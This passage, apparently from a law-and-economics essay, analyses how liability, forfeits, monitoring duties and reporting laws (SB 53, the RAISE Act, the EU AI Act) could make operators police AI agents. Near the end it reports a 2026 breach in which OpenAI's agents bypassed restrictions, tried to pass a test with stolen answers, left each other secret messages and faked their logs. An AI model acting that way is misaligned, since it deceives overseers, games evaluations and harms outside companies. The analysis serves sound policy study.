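In the five-wrongs example, a firm that doesn't monitor faces a penalty of 5*h* and expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × 5*h* = 5*h*. If it monitors, the penalty falls to 2*h*, and it expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × 2*h* = 3*h*, plus *M*. It therefore monitors whenever *M* is below 2*h*, the harm that monitoring prevents. Under a fixed penalty, it would never monitor. In 1997, Arlen and Kraakman knew of no law that worked this way.

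A stake that is too small can undo this. In the table, outsiders again prove one lie in fifty, and each lie does €8,000 of harm. If the wholesaler looks for lies, their number falls from five to three and, unless it has immunity, the chance of each being proved rises to one in two. The wholesaler refills its stake after every forfeit.

| Rule | Expected cost of never looking | Expected cost of looking | Most the wholesaler would spend on looking |
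|---|---|---|---|
| Use immunity, forfeit of €400,000 | €40,000 | €24,000 + *M* | €16,000 |
| Use immunity, forfeit of €50,000 | €5,000 | €3,000 + *M* | €2,000 |
| Forfeit of *h / p*, no limit | €40,000 | €24,000 + *M* | €16,000 |
| Forfeit of *h / p*, limited to €50,000 | €5,000 | €24,000 + *M* | Nothing |

In the last row, the limit helps only a wholesaler that never looks. Its forfeit under the formula is €400,000, but the marketplace can take only €50,000. A wholesaler that looks forfeits €16,000 per lie, which its stake covers in full, so it pays for all the harm. The marketplace could correct this by charging only €2,000 per lie to a wholesaler that looks, so that each lie costs €1,000 on average whether or not the wholesaler looks. The wholesaler would then spend up to €2,000 on looking, but it would pay for only an eighth of the harm its agent does.

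### Pretending to monitor, and keeping quiet

Arlen and Kraakman find two situations in which the adjusted penalty fails even when the stake is large enough. One is the credibility problem. If employees believe the firm's announcement that it monitors, the firm expects to pay 3*h* + *M* if it does monitor and 3 × 1/5 × 5*h* = 3*h* if it is bluffing. Bluffing therefore still saves *M*, though no longer the extra 0.9*F* it saved under a fixed fine.

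This failure may matter less for AI agents. Many agents seem to ignore warnings about monitoring, so an operator gains mainly by finding and fixing faults, which it can't do by bluffing. With the fault that recurs for a year, an operator that never looked would expect to pay 120*h* under the adjusted forfeit. One that looked and fixed the fault after a month would expect to pay 10*h*, even if its records exposed half of the first 10 wrongs. Under the fixed forfeit, it did better by not looking.

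The other failure concerns reporting, where AI operators have no such advantage. A firm that reports a wrong it has discovered pays 2*h* for certain. Suppose that outsiders would still find only one in five of the wrongs that the firm keeps to itself. The penalty for an unreported wrong that is found is then 5*h*, so silence costs 1/5 × 5*h* = *h* on average. For a false quote, the firm pays €16,000 if it reports and an average of €8,000 if it stays silent. The formula gives the right average across all wrongs, including those that never come to light, but a firm that reports gives up its chance of escaping the penalty. To make reporting worthwhile, the penalty has to depend on whether the firm reported, as it does with a self-reporting discount.

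### Who would estimate the chance of detection

To use the formula, a marketplace, insurer or auditor would have to estimate *p*, the number of wrongs that lead to a forfeit divided by the number that occur. Public reports are a poor basis for this. Among the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, some accept only security vulnerabilities while others accept any kind of incident, and the forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Only eight coordinate with other organizations, so the same problem can appear in several databases or in none. A standard form like FLARE-AI could reduce double counting. But no collection of reports includes the wrongs that nobody noticed, and estimating *p* requires counting those too.

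In Hua and colleagues' customer-service tests, better logs raised detection from as little as 16% to around 60%. If each run counts as one wrong that causes €8,000 of harm, the forfeit would fall from €50,000 to about €13,000. But those rates measure how often a verifier detects a wrong once it has the log. If only one supplier in ten filed a challenge, the 16% detection rate would fall to 1.6%, and the forfeit would be €500,000.

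A marketplace could also audit negotiations at random. Suppose it reads the full logs of 1,000 negotiations out of 100,000 and finds 10 false quotes, which suggests about 1,000 in total. If suppliers had proved 20 of them, *p* would be 2% and the forfeit €400,000. But finding 10 is consistent with a total of anywhere from about 480 to 1,840, so the right forfeit could be anywhere from €190,000 to €740,000.

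A marketplace also needs to estimate the chance of detection separately for different kinds of wrong. Suppose each of an agent's wrongs does €8,000 of harm, and half of them have a 40% chance of detection while the other half have a 2% chance. A marketplace that used the average, 21%, would set the forfeit at about €38,000. The operator would then pay an average of about €15,000 for each wrong that is easy to detect and less than €800 for each one that is hard to detect.

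Operators would have good reason to make *p* look high. If a firm in the five-wrongs example bought a useless monitoring system and persuaded the marketplace that *p* was one in two, its penalty would fall from 5*h* to 2*h*. It would expect to pay 5 × 1/5 × 2*h* = 2*h* for its five wrongs, less than the 3*h* + *M* that an honest firm with real monitoring would pay.

Poor records could have the same effect. If an agent commits 25 wrongs and five lead to forfeits, *p* is one in five, but if the operator's records show only 10 of those wrongs, *p* appears to be one in two. An operator could also earn a low forfeit honestly and then retrain its agent in a way that teaches it to hide its misconduct.

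Outside auditors might catch some of this, but they depend on what the company shows them. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

The marketplace could prevent individual operators from manipulating the estimate by using the same *p* for all of them. But then an operator that improved its monitoring would face more forfeits of the same size, which is the original problem with a fixed forfeit. As a compromise, the marketplace could lower the forfeit in steps for measures that are easy to verify, such as tamper-evident logs or a weekly review by an outside firm. Operators would probably do just enough to reach the next step. Arlen and Kraakman note that steps encourage the right amount of monitoring only if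 the reduction comes exactly when the firm reaches that amount. The marketplace would therefore have to decide how much monitoring is enough, which would in effect impose a duty to monitor.

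## Duties to monitor, investigate and report

A marketplace that lowers the forfeit for operators who monitor well has to define good monitoring. It could then go further and charge operators only when their monitoring falls short. Arlen and Kraakman show that such a duty-based rule removes both problems that strict liability creates for policing. They recommend combining it with strict liability, however, because on its own it makes careful firms pay too little.

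### Paying only for a broken duty

In the five-wrongs example, suppose the wholesaler forfeits €20,000 for each proven lie, but only if it failed to review its logs as the marketplace requires. If it never reviews them, its agent tells five lies, outsiders prove one in five, and it expects to forfeit €20,000. If it does the required reviews, its agent tells only three lies. Those lies are easier to prove, but the wholesaler pays only for the reviews, so the liability enhancement effect disappears. Under a fixed forfeit, the same reviews would raise its expected forfeits by €10,000.

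The credibility problem also disappears if an adjudicator can find out afterwards whether the monitoring took place. A brokerage that only pretended to tape its brokers' calls would expect to pay 3 × 1/5 × €20,000 = €12,000, even if every broker believed it. It would do better to tape the calls if taping cost less than that. Arlen and Kraakman point out that a large enough penalty might lead a firm to monitor even if this deterred nobody. Under such a penalty, an operator would read its logs even if monitoring did not deter its agent, and it could then repair the faults it found.

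The drawback is that a careful wholesaler no longer pays for the harm its agent does. The three remaining lies cost suppliers €24,000, and none of that comes out of the stake. The wholesaler will use the agent more than it should, and it has little reason to take any precaution that the marketplace hasn't required. For example, it wouldn't spend €500 on a filter that would stop one more lie and save suppliers €8,000.

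Arlen and Kraakman doubt that a court could list every useful precaution, even if the marketplace tried to require them all. A pay scheme that rewards good work may also reward fraud, for example, and a court would struggle to say when the scheme had gone too far. Telling an agent to get the lowest possible price raises much the same difficulty. Arlen and Kraakman would rely on duties alone only where the market already penalizes a firm for its wrongs. Suppliers can't impose that penalty by taking their business elsewhere if they never discover a lie.

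Defining the duty to monitor may be easier. According to Arlen and Kraakman, a court only has to ask whether some further measure would have prevented more harm than it cost, not work out the ideal amount of monitoring. Suppose the wholesaler reviews its logs monthly, and about once a year a fault makes its agent tell lies at a rate of ten a month. Monthly reviews would find the fault after about two weeks on average, and weekly reviews after three or four days. Weekly reviews would therefore prevent about four lies a year, or €32,000 of harm. If they cost an extra €3,000, the wholesaler should have done them.

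For an AI agent, the court would mainly have to estimate how much sooner the operator would have found the fault with better monitoring. For employees, it would also have to estimate how many people a higher chance of detection would deter. A court that already knows about an AI agent's fault may still overestimate how easy it was to find. Uncertainty about the standard can also lead firms to monitor too much or too little, even if courts apply it correctly on average.

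### A high default penalty and a lower residual one

Composite liability makes a firm pay both for its agent's wrong and for its own failure to police. Every established wrong carries a high *default penalty*, but a firm that monitored, investigated and reported as required pays a smaller *residual penalty*. In the simplest version, each penalty equals the harm divided by the chance of detection. The default penalty uses the chance without policing, and the residual penalty uses the chance with good policing. In the five-wrongs example, the penalties are 5*h* and 2*h*, the same amounts as with a forfeit adjusted for detection. The firm again compares 5*h* with 3*h* + *M*, so it monitors whenever *M* is less than 2*h* and still pays for the harm its agents do.

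The two rules differ once the firm has found a wrong and must decide whether to report it. The firm pays the residual of 2*h* if it reports, and the default of 5*h* if it stays silent and outsiders find the wrong. If *g* is the probability that they find it, silence costs *g* × 5*h* on average, so the firm reports only if *g* is at least 0.4. In general, the default must be at least the residual divided by *g* for the firm to report. If outsiders would find only one in five of the wrongs that the firm already knows about, the default has to rise to 10*h*.

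The marketplace can raise the default in this way without making careful firms pay too much, because they never pay it. Raising a fixed fine, by contrast, would also increase what careful firms pay for the wrongs they fail to prevent. Arlen and Kraakman see a danger in a very high default only if adjudicators make mistakes, because a firm that fears a wrong verdict may spend too much on monitoring.

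A default of 5*h* is also too low to stop a firm from only pretending to monitor, because pretending still saves it *M*, as it does under the adjusted forfeit. Arlen and Kraakman note that the default must be adjusted when employees can't see the monitoring. At 10*h*, pretending costs the firm 6*h*, so real monitoring is cheaper whenever *M* is less than 3*h*. So in this example, the default that makes the firm report when *g* is 0.2 also makes its threat to monitor credible.

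### How large the stake must be

If each lie does €8,000 of harm, the residual forfeit is €16,000. The table shows the default the marketplace would need and whether the wholesaler's €50,000 stake could cover it.

| Chance that outsiders find a lie the wholesaler knows about | Default forfeit needed | Does the stake cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €40,000 | Yes |
| 40% | €40,000 | Yes |
| 20% | €80,000 | No |
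| 10% | €160,000 | No |
| 2% | €800,000 | No |

Below 40%, the stake must be as large as is needed to encourage reporting, which can be much more than monitoring requires. In this example, if monitoring costs €1,000 and employees or counterparties can see it, a default of just over €25,000 is enough to make it worthwhile.

When *g* is 20%, a wholesaler with €50,000 at stake expects to lose only €10,000 by hiding a lie, so it won't pay €16,000 to report one. If the marketplace cut this residual to €10,000, the wholesaler would monitor and report, but it would expect to pay only €15,000 for the €24,000 of harm that its agent still did. The marketplace could instead raise *g* to 32%. Hiding a lie would then cost €16,000 on average, so the residual could stay at €16,000.

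Each forfeit also weakens the incentive to report later misconduct. Suppose *g* is 40% and the wholesaler would lose its entire stake for a hidden lie. Hiding the first lie would cost it €20,000 on average, so it reports the lie and forfeits €16,000. With €34,000 left, hiding a second lie would cost it only €13,600 on average, less than the €16,000 forfeit for reporting, so it keeps quiet. To prevent this, the marketplace would need to require the wholesaler to refill its stake after each report.

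Arlen and Kraakman also suggest inspecting the monitoring of firms with few assets before any misconduct comes to light. If reviewing the logs costs €1,000 a month and the marketplace inspects one operator in ten each month, a penalty of just over €10,000 for a missed review makes the review worthwhile. The €50,000 stake covers that penalty, and nobody has to prove that the agent lied. A duty to report is harder to enforce this way, because an inspector generally has to discover a wrong before showing that the operator concealed it.

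### Credits in the US Sentencing Guidelines

Arlen and Kraakman's main example of composite liability is the US Sentencing Guidelines for organizations, which took effect in 1991. They approved of the basic approach but criticized almost every detail of the version in force in 1997. Under that version, a court multiplied a base fine, often equal to the financial loss from the crime, by a number that depended on the firm's culpability. A firm could lower the multiplier by having an effective compliance programme, reporting the crime, cooperating and accepting responsibility.

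The credit for reporting didn't depend on how likely the government was to find the crime. For a large firm, reporting, cooperating and accepting responsibility might lower the maximum multiplier from 4 to 2. With a base fine of $10 million, the firm would pay $20 million if it reported and $40 million if the government caught it, so it would report only if its chance of being caught was at least one in two. For a smaller firm, the multiplier might fall from 2.4 to 0.4, so it would report if its chance of being caught was at least one in six. This difference had no basis in how easily the government could detect their crimes.

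The Guidelines also gave no credit for monitoring if a senior manager took part in the crime, so the firm then faced something close to the old strict rule. A firm that monitored well but didn't report promptly also lost its credit for monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman object that a firm that doubts its staff will report misconduct may then give up on monitoring as well. They usually prefer separate credit for monitoring and reporting, so that a firm that does only one still pays less than a firm that does neither.

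Because a firm had to act promptly and usually had to plead guilty to show that it accepted responsibility, it might have to confess before it knew whether its employees had done anything wrong. The marketplace could have the same problem if an operator must report within days but needs weeks to reconstruct what its agent did. A preliminary report that preserved the operator's credit without admitting misconduct would help.

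Finally, the fines that remained after credit were too low. A firm with full credit paid at most 80% of the base fine, and some paid as little as 5%. Compensation to victims could bring the total to somewhat less than twice the harm, but a firm that paid for fewer than half of its wrongs would still pay less overall than the harm it caused. Prosecutors reduced these fines further when they declined to charge firms that came forward.

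That practice also makes it harder to interpret Coffee's finding that only five of more than 3,000 sentenced corporations received credit for reporting themselves. Firms that report may avoid prosecution and so never appear in the sentencing data. The small number is consistent with weak incentives to report, but it doesn't measure how often firms reported.

### Compliance programmes for show

If a compliance programme reduces penalties, a firm may adopt one for that reason alone. Krawiec, in *Organizational Misconduct*, argues that many American firms have done so. In 2005, when the article appeared, an effective programme could reduce a fine under the Guidelines by up to 60%. Courts can easily check for a written code, staff training and a complaints procedure, but a firm can have all of these without changing how it does business. More than 90% of the 500 largest US companies had ethics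 codes by the mid-1990s, so a code does little to distinguish one company from another.

Krawiec's examples include sexual harassment lawsuits in which some lower courts treated a written policy and a complaints procedure as enough to show that an employer had taken reasonable care. Yet in surveys that Krawiec cites, only 2% to 15% of victims used such procedures. Those who didn't often feared retaliation or expected nothing to come of a complaint.

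Several large studies also found more misconduct at organizations with the kinds of compliance programme that courts reward. Krawiec concludes that some of these programmes are window dressing. The studies support this conclusion but don't prove it, since companies with the most misconduct may also have the most reason to adopt a programme. Still, the studies make it hard to argue that having a programme is good evidence that it works.

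*Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999) compares compliance to insurance. A firm buys just enough compliance to shift liability away from itself, and then has less reason to be careful. The blame falls on "wayward" junior employees, and the firm's own lawyers sometimes help prosecutors build cases against them. An operator can't shift a fine onto an AI agent that owns nothing, but it could blame the employee who wrote the agent's instructions.

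A substantial residual penalty largely answers Laufer's objection, because a firm that has done its duty still pays when its agents do harm. It doesn't answer Krawiec's, because a firm whose sham programme fools the court pays the residual penalty when it should pay the default penalty. In the five-wrongs example, that firm's expected cost would fall from 5*h* to 2*h* plus the cost of the sham programme, while an honest firm would pay 3*h* + *M*.

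Krawiec would therefore keep strict liability, protect what firms learn from their own monitoring, and reduce penalties only when a programme has produced useful information about misconduct. Arlen and Kraakman consider a similar rule, under which a firm gets the full reduction only if it reports a wrong before the government finds it. Courts then don't have to decide whether a firm that reported nothing really found nothing. But a diligent firm that was slightly too slow would lose part of its reduction, and firms might waste money on monitoring to be first.

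Arlen has since become more doubtful about what courts can judge, at least where directors are personally liable. In *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark*, Arlen (2023) argues that neither courts nor regulators can reliably tell whether a company's efforts to deter misconduct are effective, because their effectiveness depends on pay, promotion and many other decisions throughout the company. The best single indicator is the misconduct the company detects. Arlen would therefore give directors narrower duties: to set up a system for detecting misconduct, make sure they hear about serious suspected violations, and oversee the investigations.

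These duties depend on each other. If directors had to act on whatever they heard but had no duty to detect misconduct, they might prefer a system that found nothing. Likewise, requiring the wholesaler to report lies it knows about, but not to review its logs, would give it another reason to leave the logs unread.

### What an adjudicator could check

Some duties are easier to verify for AI agents than for employees, because software can record what happened and when. The table lists four duties that a marketplace might impose on the wholesaler.

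| Duty | How to check it | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every log for a year | Compare the logs with digital fingerprints held by someone else | Actions that the software never recorded |
| Review every negotiation | Compare the list of reviewed negotiations with the marketplace's own list | Careless reviews, and deals made elsewhere |
| Look into each warning within three days | Compare the time of the warning with the time of the response | Misconduct that an insensitive monitor never flagged |
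| Report each wrong within 60 days | Compare the date in the log with the date of the report | Wrongs that nobody has found |

The first duty is the most useful, because an adjudicator needs the logs to check the other three. Under Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme, a missing or altered log is grounds for payment. A composite rule could charge an operator the default forfeit in the same circumstances, so destroying evidence wouldn't lower its penalty. Honest operators sometimes lose data too, so the rule might need an exception for failures that an outside technician can confirm.

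A duty to review a fixed share of the logs would be easy to verify but might achieve little. A random 1% sample would probably have missed all three break-ins Anthropic found in July 2026. The marketplace would do better to require automated monitoring of every log and human review of whatever the monitor flagged.

Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to have less trouble assessing durable equipment, such as tape recorders, than human effort. Monitoring of AI agents should therefore be easier to assess, since software can do much of it and an adjudicator can test the software. The marketplace could give the wholesaler's monitor logs containing known false quotes and count how many it finds. This would show whether the monitor works, which a written policy can't do. The marketplace would need new examples for each test, because an operator might tune its monitor to pass.

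Human judgement is much harder to assess than compliance with a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic might both have met a deadline for responding to warnings in the summer of 2026, yet OpenAI let its tests resume before the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic's first search missed a break-in. To decide whether either company had been careless, an adjudicator would need to know much more about the tests, and would be deciding after the harm was known.

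An adjudicator would also struggle to verify that an operator had fixed a fault. The independent monitor that Hochberg recommends would help, but some faults appear too rarely for a short test to find.

### The dispute over liability for AI developers

Legal scholars disagree on a related question in tort law, which lets people sue for civil wrongs. Ramakrishnan wants negligence to be the main basis for suing the developers of advanced AI models, so that a developer would usually be liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil favours strict liability. Ramakrishnan argues that both rules discourage developers from investigating the harm their models do, although for partly different reasons.

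Under a negligence rule, a developer can use records of its testing to show that it was careful. But the same records may help a victim prove that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew of the danger. Proof of knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the victim's loss. Testing records could help either side in one lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week, and OpenAI replies that its testing was thorough and that the model passed.

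Strict liability would solve only part of this problem. A victim wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but evidence of carelessness could still increase the damages. And because the victim would have to prove little besides causation, evidence that a model caused harm would be more likely to make the developer pay.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers, so if a criminal uses it for a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model was involved. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers, its logs might show the attacker's requests. The developer can therefore reduce its liability by publishing the weights, which is more dangerous, much as an operator can by switching off its logs.

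Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack does $1 million of harm, and the victim can prove the model's role 50% of the time if the developer has logs and 5% of the time if it has published the weights. Under strict liability, an attack costs the developer an average of $500,000 if it has logs and $50,000 if it has published the weights. Publishing the weights is cheaper for the developer unless it leads to at least ten times as many attacks.

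Under negligence, a court might treat the logged release as careful and the open one as careless. An attack would then cost the developer nothing with logs and $50,000 without them, so the developer would prefer to keep logs. This again shows the advantage of duty-based liability, since evidence can't make a developer liable if it has done what the law requires. But if courts wrongly found the careful developer negligent one time in ten, an attack would cost it $50,000 on average either way. Ramakrishnan's example therefore supports negligence only where developers can be fairly confident that a court will recognize reasonable care.

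Weil's case for strict liability, as Ramakrishnan presents it, is about harm that negligence law might not cover. A plaintiff who claims negligence usually identifies a precaution that the defendant should have taken. Weil argues that there may be no such precaution if a model does something that current science can't predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find it negligent to release the model at all, as courts have said of drugs too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

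Weil also argues that a developer that chose not to look for problems might escape liability under negligence. A victim has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. If the carelessness was a failure to test, the victim must show that testing would have prevented the harm, which is hard when nobody ran the tests and nobody fully understands the model. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the required proof of causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. They have done so when a manufacturer gave no warning and nobody could prove that the victim would have heeded one.

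Composite liability can avoid this difficulty. It imposes the default penalty because the firm failed to monitor. Arlen and Kraakman note that the government generally needn't prove that this failure caused the wrong. A marketplace could write the same rule into its contracts. The supplier would have to prove that the agent lied, but not that reviewing the logs would have prevented the lie.

### When the harm exceeds what a developer owns

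Ramakrishnan also prefers a negligence rule because a catastrophe could bankrupt even a large developer. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three levels of safety. The table shows what each level would cost the developer in safety spending and expected liability.

| Safety measures | Spending | Chance of catastrophe | Cost under strict liability | Cost under negligence if advanced measures are enough | Cost under negligence if only comprehensive measures are enough |
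|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic measures, because it can't lose more than $5 billion however much harm it does. Ramakrishnan says that negligence would give it a significant incentive to adopt stronger ones. This is true of the advanced measures in the example, if a court would accept them as reasonable care. But neither rule makes the comprehensive measures worthwhile for the developer, even though they are by far the best for society, reducing the expected harm from $2 billion to $200 million. If a court required them, the developer would go back to the basic measures and risk bankruptcy.

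A developer that discovers it has already done enormous harm may become more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that it could gamble on risky new projects before a court reaches judgment, hoping to earn enough to survive. An operator that expected to lose its entire stake would be similarly tempted.

Ramakrishnan suggests several changes that legislatures could make. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra if it had failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or alternatively if it had not taken reasonable measures to do so. It could also pay extra for not employing competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors could become personally liable for that failure. The developer could face further penalties for omitting a safety measure that a comparable developer used, if the omission plausibly led to the catastrophe.

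The extra payment for nondisclosure closely resembles a default penalty, with ordinary damages as the residual, and it too may need to be larger than many developers could pay. If a developer pays $1 billion for an incident it discloses and has a one-in-twenty chance of exposure if it keeps quiet, the total for a concealed incident would have to be at least $20 billion to remove the incentive to conceal. The penalties also apply only after a victim has won in court, so they do little about incidents that nobody can trace to a model.

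Ramakrishnan himself doubts that any such changes to liability would be enough, especially for the most advanced models, whose risks few people outside the companies that build them understand. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate those risks and should give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do so before anyone is harmed.

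## Reporting laws and detection by outsiders

If outsiders discover one false quote in ten, a wholesaler that hides a lie expects to lose only €2,000, a tenth of its €20,000 forfeit. A regulator or marketplace can raise that expected loss by adding a separate penalty for failing to report or by making outsiders more likely to find the lie.

Let *P* be the penalty for silence, which the operator pays on top of the forfeit, *F*, if outsiders find a wrong that it knew about. With no discount for reporting, the operator pays *F* if it reports and *g*(*F* + *P*) on average if it doesn't. It will therefore report only if

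*P* ≥ *F*(1 − *g*) / *g*.

The table applies this to the wholesaler. The last two columns are alternatives, since either the discount or the penalty would be enough by itself.

| Chance that outsiders find a known lie | Expected cost of hiding it | Discount needed | Penalty for silence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €2,000 | 90% | €180,000 |
| 25% | €5,000 | 75% | €60,000 |
| 50% | €10,000 | 50% | €20,000 |
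| 80% | €16,000 | 20% | €5,000 |

A penalty for failing to report misconduct works like the high default penalty under composite liability. If a regulator can collect it from the operator's other assets, the penalty can exceed the stake.

Better outside detection can also give an operator a reason to monitor, which a penalty for silence can't do. In the five-wrongs example, the authorities detect one wrong in five if the firm doesn't monitor and one in two if it does. Suppose they instead detected two in five without monitoring, and still one in two with it. The firm would then expect to pay 2*F* if it didn't monitor and 1.5*F* + *M* if it did, so even with a fixed fine it would monitor whenever *M* was less than half of *F*.

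### What AI companies must report

California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI laws, they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
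- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

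New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition, as Fischer and Presta explain in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). Both take effect at the start of 2027 and set a 72-hour deadline.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | $1 million per violation |
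| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. If such a company saw a one-in-twenty chance that outsiders would expose a concealed incident, the fine would add at most $50,000 to the expected cost of concealing it, less than 0.01% of the company's annual revenue. But reporting may do the company little harm, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. The state may still share them with the legislature, the governor or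 the federal government.

The wholesaler has no duty under any of these laws, because it uses another company's model. A marketplace that wanted reports from it would have to require them by contract.

Federal law imposes no general duty on AI developers to report dangerous behaviour. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), Merken and Scarcella list narrower rules that might apply. For example, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. One bill in Congress would require AI companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another proposal would let the Secretary of Commerce demand evidence that companies were taking precautions against harm.

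*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement in September between the White House and six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the task force set no specific penalty.

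The task force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines incidents much more broadly than California does. Under the guidance, an agent causes a "control incident" if it takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if no outsider is affected. The guidance also covers near misses and recommends that companies keep tamper-resistant logs.

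By November, the task force was apparently considering incentives as well as threats. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that voluntarily report incidents. But EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, describes a discussion about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, so it is unclear whether the developers of misbehaving agents would benefit.

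### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

On August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office's spokesperson said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) reach a similar but more tentative conclusion in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm on a scale the breach didn't approach. The fourth requires no injury, but the breach would have had to meet all of its conditions.

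- **Deception.** OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available method, without trying to hide anything from OpenAI.
- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** The breach happened during a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI hadn't designed the test to produce an attack on a real company. The breach arguably meets this condition.
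- **Materially higher catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in that injured nobody and did limited financial damage is a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July and the official spoke in August, both before outside investigators published their findings. The investigators reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings strengthen the case that the agents were deceptive but don't establish how much the breach raised catastrophic risk. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen, and OpenAI's agents did both. But it counts them only where they create a foreseeable risk of catastrophic harm.

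Even the legislature summarized the law too narrowly. In its background paper for the August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that companies must report incidents causing death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The committee left out deception, the only category in the law that could plausibly have applied.

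Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need a full investigation to decide whether an incident meets these conditions, although the purpose of a report is to tell the government that something needs investigating. They would require companies to report events likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failure of safeguards. Companies would then report more minor events, but the extra reports would take little work because California requires little more than a date and a short description. The state would need enough staff to identify the important reports.

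The law may change. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office, which considered the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta note that the EU's definition of a serious incident arguably didn't cover the breach either. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. Because fines can reach 3% of turnover, a company unsure whether it must report has good reason to. OpenAI may also have reported because the breach was already public.

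### Why a duty to report can reward ignorance

SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the incident. A company doesn't have to report incidents it hasn't discovered, so the duty can discourage it from looking for them.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has told one lie, and outsiders have a one-in-ten chance of discovering it. Without a duty to report, the lie costs the wholesaler €2,000 on average, whether or not it has read its logs. Now suppose the marketplace adds a €200,000 penalty for hiding a known lie. Hiding the lie would cost 1/10 × €220,000 = €22,000 on average, so a wholesaler that knows about it will report it and forfeit €20,000. But a wholesaler that hasn't read its logs still expects to pay only €2,000, so finding the lie would cost it an extra €18,000. It would read its logs only if doing so prevented more than nine further lies, at €2,000 each.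 Preventing ten would also cover a €1,000 cost of reading the logs.

A duty to look can cancel this advantage if the penalty for not looking is large enough. If reading the logs costs €1,000 and prevents no further lies, the wholesaler saves €19,000 by not looking. If the marketplace checks one operator in ten, the penalty would have to exceed €190,000. If the marketplace also cut the forfeit for a reported lie to €2,000, a penalty of just over €10,000 would be enough. The duty to look and the discount therefore work best together, backed by the penalty for silence.

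SB 53 gives large developers a limited duty to look for critical safety incidents. They must publish a plan that includes how they identify these incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. But each company writes its own plan, so it can avoid a violation by promising little. The law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty that depends on risk assessments gives companies an incentive to skip them or do them badly, unless the law sets minimum requirements.

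SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. A company that has avoided learning about a problem may find it easier to say in good faith that it did not know of it, though a court could still ask whether its confidence was reasonable.

### Who else could find the misconduct

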